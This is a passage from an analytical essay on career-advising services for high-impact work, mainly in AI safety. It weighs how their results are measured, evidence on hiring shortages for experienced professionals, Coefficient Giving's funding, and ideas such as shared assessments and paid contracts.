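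Cases like Dana's may be fairly common. The free bootcamp described in *Make your high-impact career pivot* connects participants with all four services and with Animal Advocacy Careers. None of the four appears to publish how many of its successful clients also used another service. They could find out by adding a question to their follow-up surveys.

### A comparison that would work

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) uses a stricter unit than a career transition. One unit is roughly the benefit of a top candidate, who would not otherwise have been available, taking an average job at an effective animal charity. It estimated that its course had produced five units from the people it knew had found relevant jobs. The unit makes clear how much credit the organization is claiming, but the number still depends on interviews and judgment.

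A control group would be more convincing, and Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two trials that had one. The organization randomly chose about half of the 134 applicants for a one-hour advising call and about half of the 321 applicants for a nine-week online course, and told the others that it couldn't help them. After six months, the people it had chosen seemed to have made more progress in their careers than the others, though their attitudes had hardly changed. Calls seemed slightly more effective per person, but the course cost about 30% as much per applicant.

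These results are tentative. People in the control group were less likely to answer the second survey, so those who did may not have been typical. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reanalyzed the data and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up people's jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, a measure that doesn't depend on who answers a survey or who wants to please the adviser. This comparison also looked promising, but many people need longer than that to change careers.

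HIP could do something similar without turning away its best applicants. It could compare the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar, or it could choose among these borderline applicants at random. After one and two years, someone who didn't know which group each person was in could check that person's job on LinkedIn against a definition of a high-impact job written in advance.

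A study needs about 200 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 20% success rate from a 10% one. HIP's latest rounds had about 105 participants each, and only some of those were borderline, so HIP would need several years to recruit enough people. 80,000 Hours turns away thousands of applicants a year and could do it much sooner. Some of the people it turned away would go on to Probably Good or HIP, so the study would measure how much a call adds to the help people can get elsewhere, which is arguably what a donor to 80,000 Hours should want to know.

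A common definition of a career transition would be an easier first step. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given large grants to both HIP and Probably Good, and could ask them to use it when reporting their results.

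## Does the field need more career services for experienced people?

In 2024, High Impact Professionals (HIP) asked for $30,000 on Manifund, a website where people donate to charitable projects, to run another round of its Impact Accelerator Program. Tony Gao gave $20 but questioned the need for the course, because more people seemed to want high-impact jobs than there were jobs. Donors avoid a charity that already has more money than it can use, and Gao thought the same reasoning applied to a job market with too many applicants. If so, HIP was subsidizing something already in oversupply.

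Another donor, Jason, replied that experienced professionals were relatively scarce and that people in their twenties were in better supply. HIP's director, Nina Friedrich, argued that employers still struggle to find exceptional mid-career and senior people, and that the best candidate is often much stronger than the next. She added that HIP's participants don't all compete for existing jobs, since some start or advise organizations, join boards, or found companies to donate the profits.

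### What an extra applicant adds

Gao's comparison with an overfunded charity is a little too harsh. The charity can't use another dollar, but an employer with plenty of applicants can still gain from one more if that person is the best. The gain is how much better the new person is than the runner-up, which is why HIP asks employers about that difference when estimating its impact.

The gap between the best applicant and the second best tends to shrink as the number of applicants grows. If ability follows a bell curve with the same spread as IQ scores, the best of 10 applicants will be about 8 points ahead of the second best on average, but the best of 500 will be less than 5 points ahead. A commenter under *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* similarly argued that organizations with 300 to 500 applicants per position can pick the top one, but may turn away many people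 who are about as capable, some of whom give up and find other work.

Friedrich could still be right about senior jobs. If 500 people apply to be chief operating officer, perhaps only three have run a growing organization and also understand AI risk. The employer is then effectively choosing among three people, and on the same assumptions the expected gap is nearly 13 points. Her claim depends on how many applicants are seriously qualified, which can't be inferred from the total number of applications.

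Her point about founders is stronger, because a founder can create jobs for other people. Coefficient Giving has also said it wants more founders, and lukeprog (2025) wrote on its behalf in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the AI safety work they would like to support, such as policy work in neglected countries. But HIP doesn't appear to publish how many of its career transitions involve founding something, so it's hard to say how far this answers Gao. Board members don't take a paid job from anyone, though they contribute much less time than employees.

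### The case for recruiting experienced people

Successif's case for concentrating on experienced people was that they need less training and can manage others. 80,000 Hours has since made a similar argument in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which describes a lack of executives and research managers and particularly encourages people who have managed and expanded a team of 30 or more. It notes that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well.

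80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. In both, AI safety organizations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. Demand may grow further, since some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years. One nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to 80 within a year.

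Job ads also support this. According to *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers three years of AI safety listings on 80,000 Hours' job board, leadership jobs most often require management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy skills. Research and technical skills matter much less for these jobs.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the shortage of senior researchers to supervise juniors makes organizations extremely selective, so they turn away promising people. Hiring one good supervisor might therefore make room for several juniors. This is perhaps the best reply to Gao, who treats the number of jobs as fixed, but it applies mainly to people with research experience.

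Other evidence from 80,000 Hours weakens the case for long experience. In *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organizations working on AI safety described whom they struggled to hire. The hardest to find were great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew the field. Many people in their twenties could fit one of the last three descriptions. Several respondents said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI for most non-research jobs from a course or fellowship. 80,000 Hours concluded that people often don't need ten or more years of experience to contribute.

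Employers can also promote their own staff. 80,000 Hours says that many AI safety organizations have done this because they struggle to find experienced managers who understand their thinking. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in someone who could stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy. Experienced people who use a career service are therefore competing with younger staff who already work at these organizations.

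Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI safety, so these surveys can't support the case for more experienced people in global health or animal welfare. That case may be just as strong.

### 670 applications for one job

Two people who had taken part in the IAP and were trying to move into AI safety published two articles in 2026 about why the move was so difficult. They based the first on seven interviews and one written response, after approaching about 20 organizations. They concluded that a personal connection was the most reliable way into operations and management jobs. One leader of a small research organization had solved a hiring problem through a referral. Several interviewees thought that a competent senior person could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, though a commenter who had run an AI safety group doubted this could happen without a lot of mentoring.

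The second article is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 organization leaders and talent practitioners. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, and 13 called this the most complicated career change they had made. One organization had received 670 applications for one special projects job. Hiring managers spent between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application, yet jobs stayed open for months. Some organizations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

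Candidates bear much of the burden of this caution. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. A four-hour application process with 500 candidates takes 2,000 hours of their time, 1,996 of them from people who don't get the job.

Employers and outsiders also have trouble understanding each other. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values, such as which events a candidate had attended, that mostly tested familiarity with the community. Three organizations found outside credentials hard to interpret, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although public health work often involves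 making decisions with very little information.

Many candidates got little or no feedback. A rejected applicant may not know whether to learn a new skill or just describe an old one better, and seven interviewees considered feedback one of the field's best opportunities to improve. Seven of the professionals no longer felt that continuing was sustainable. Five had turned to building their own projects, so some of the founders in Friedrich's argument may have begun as rejected applicants.

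Hiring managers have reasons to be careful. 80,000 Hours says a senior manager may have to set priorities on behalf of leaders who think AI could cause human extinction within ten years, and ordinary nonprofit experience doesn't prepare people for that. Small teams also have little time to train anyone. Interviewees described AI-generated applications as a growing problem, and one recruiter had met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés.

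The interviews give mixed support to Friedrich's claim about the best candidate. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed immediately qualified. Another organization found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Candidates who look similar on paper may perform very differently at work, so a quick look at 670 résumés is a poor way to choose between them.

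The sample is small and largely self-selected. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after the first article, which described a broken path into the field, and people who had changed jobs easily had little reason to reply. The results don't separate people who had succeeded from those still looking. The interviews are useful for learning how hiring goes wrong, but seven people on the employers' side are too few to show how often it does.

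### Too few jobs or poor matching?

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, gave a similar account in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026). Marais described treating paid work as a side project for six months while redesigning websites for two AI safety organizations as a volunteer. Advisers at Probably Good and another service had said the field needed these skills, though job boards seldom listed them. By June, Marais had promising leads but no paid contract in AI safety.

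Some readers doubted that the field was short of "generalists", a loose term for people who work in neither research nor policy. A user called DW11 argued that if demand were huge, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and that the field was at most short of highly skilled generalists. Another commenter on Marais's post criticized the common advice to write publicly about AI, and saw such expectations as a sign of "too much supply and not enough money and demand".

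Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared the doubts about public writing and thought candidates should instead demonstrate success in the work they wanted to do. He also found it hard to advertise for highly skilled people. Putting "senior" in the job title might deter talented young applicants, and asking people he trusted for referrals wouldn't reach anyone outside his own circle.

Either a shortage of jobs or poor matching would lead to long application processes and unpaid work. The empty posts are better evidence of poor matching, because an employer with hundreds of suitable applicants should be able to hire one quickly. But they don't rule out a surplus of applicants, since there can easily be too many people for most jobs and too few for a handful of senior ones.

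Another advice service would help only some of these people. If it taught experienced managers what AI safety employers want to know, it could add to the small group of serious candidates. But if it mainly encouraged more people to apply, the organization with 670 applications might get 700 and spend even less time on each.

### Coefficient Giving's money

Coefficient Giving expects career services to do much more. It announced in *Going Bigger* (March 2026) that its program for careers and charitable giving had nearly three times as much money available as in previous years. It was considering ideas such as coaching for senior professionals and headhunting. Within three to five years, it hopes the organizations it funds will together produce more than 1,000 career changes a year.

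According to Coefficient Giving's *RFP on Effective Careers*, its call for proposals that spring, careers made up only about 20% of the program's portfolio, and Coefficient Giving wanted to raise that share. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that the call drew 474 applications, although Coefficient Giving had estimated only a 25% chance of getting more than 40. In August it announced $13,075,301 for 28 organizations, up from an original estimate of about $5 million.

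Coefficient Giving had aimed to focus partly on mid-career and senior people, because many existing services favor students. Several of the new grants went to organizations with an audience like HIP's. Escape the City helps people leave consulting, finance and technology jobs, and Pivot to Good plans to send corporate professionals to established programs. Many of the strongest applicants came from outside effective altruism, and some were new to the funder. There were therefore more career services for experienced people than their main funder had realized.

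Coefficient Giving has also supported at least three of the four services compared here, through grants it made under its old name, Open Philanthropy:

| Recipient | Grant | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP (2025) | $251,110 | Two years | About $126,000 |
| Successif (2024) | $1,149,000 | Two years | About $575,000 |
| Probably Good (2024) | $2,000,000 | Two years | $1,000,000 |

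Open Philanthropy lists its grant to HIP in *High Impact Professionals General Support 2025* (2025), its grant to Successif in *Successif Career Advising 2024* (2024), and its grant to Probably Good in *Probably Good General Support 2024* (2024). Including three smaller grants, its awards to Probably Good total about $3 million.

HIP's yearly share would cover about four-fifths of the $154,000 that its impact multiplier implies it spent in 2025. That money might be hard to replace, since HIP's 2024 appeal raised only $978. HIP had said it could operate until February 2025, and Longterm Wiki dates the new grant to January that year. If the grant's two years began then, they are about to end.

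This reliance on one funder makes demand hard to judge. Clients don't pay, so a service can grow without showing that anyone would pay for it. It could also close because the funder changed its priorities, even if clients and employers still found it useful. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker has said that the organization would ideally provide around half of a grantee's budget, but provides 70–100% for many newer grantees.

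The 474 applications show that many organizations want to run career programs, but not that employers want more candidates. Coefficient Giving says it judged the most common type of grant, for career advising and fellowships linked to effective altruism, by how many high-impact transitions a program could produce for its cost. That measure doesn't address Gao's concern unless it also subtracts what the runner-up would have achieved in the same job. Coefficient Giving estimates that each dollar will create about $5,500 of social benefit, but describes the estimate as early and uncertain. It still lists the value of different kinds of career change among its open questions.

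Coefficient Giving's new grants are mostly for one or two years and not renewable by default (Basnak and Capuano 2026, *Request for Proposals*). Basnak explained that they were more experimental than usual and that Coefficient Giving didn't want to commit most of its budget to renewals. It may keep supporting organizations that do well. But experienced people can take more than a year to change careers, so a new service might have to ask for more money before its first clients have found jobs.

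Coefficient Giving could get better evidence of demand by asking employers how long their senior posts stay empty, how many finalists they would have been happy to hire, and whether they would pay part of the cost of a search. An employer that wouldn't pay even a small fee probably doesn't consider the shortage very serious.

### More organizations, more capacity or different services

One argument for more organizations is that people respond to different kinds of help, and Probably Good has argued that having several teams with different approaches is useful. New organizations make the most sense where few services exist. Coefficient Giving found that career support was limited in low- and middle-income countries, where many high-impact organizations work, and its grants include one for a career platform in India. Experienced people outside AI have also had fewer options since 80,000 Hours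 narrowed its focus in 2025. Another general adviser for English-speaking professionals interested in AI would add less.

Existing organizations could use more capacity, but the benefit depends on how they use it. Talent-matching organizations told the 2026 interviewers that they were struggling to keep up with demand. HIP runs its program with volunteers and a very small staff, and could easily spend more on it. But its rounds have already grown fivefold, and the share of participants known to have changed careers has fallen. Extra staff might do more good by staying in touch with graduates and getting to know employers than by filling more places on the course.

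The interviews most strongly support different services, particularly ones that help employers choose between applicants, which could include a shared assessment. If 200 people apply for the same five operations jobs and each employer sets a four-hour test, the applicants spend 4,000 hours on tests. A single six-hour test that all five employers accepted would take 1,200 hours and leave more time to design it well and give applicants feedback.

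One interviewee described the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship as a precedent. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analyzing problems. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has many small employers with different beliefs, so a shared test would probably work best for skills they all need, such as managing a project or running a hiring round. Each employer could still ask about its own strategy. Employers should also remain free to interview people who fail, because a flawed test could otherwise exclude a good candidate from every job.

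Employers may also need help before anyone applies. Interviewees described job ads that combined several unrelated roles or used titles unknown outside the field, and interviewers who were still learning how to assess operations or communications staff. An experienced recruiter shared by ten small organizations could fix many of these problems at a lower cost than ten separate recruiters. Coefficient Giving already funds a marketing firm, Good Impressions, to help its grantees, because lean organizations hesitate to pay for a service before they have seen it work. The same reasoning would apply to funding a shared recruiter.

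Short paid contracts could help both employers and experienced professionals. In a comment on Marais's post, Mark Aiken suggested hiring outsiders for limited projects, such as writing a communications strategy or simplifying a recruitment process. Several hiring managers have told 80,000 Hours that contracting is an underused, low-risk option. The employer gets some useful work and sees how the person does it, and the professional can try the field without giving up a salary for six months. HIP already matches IAP participants with organizations that want skilled volunteers, so it could try matching them with paid contracts too.
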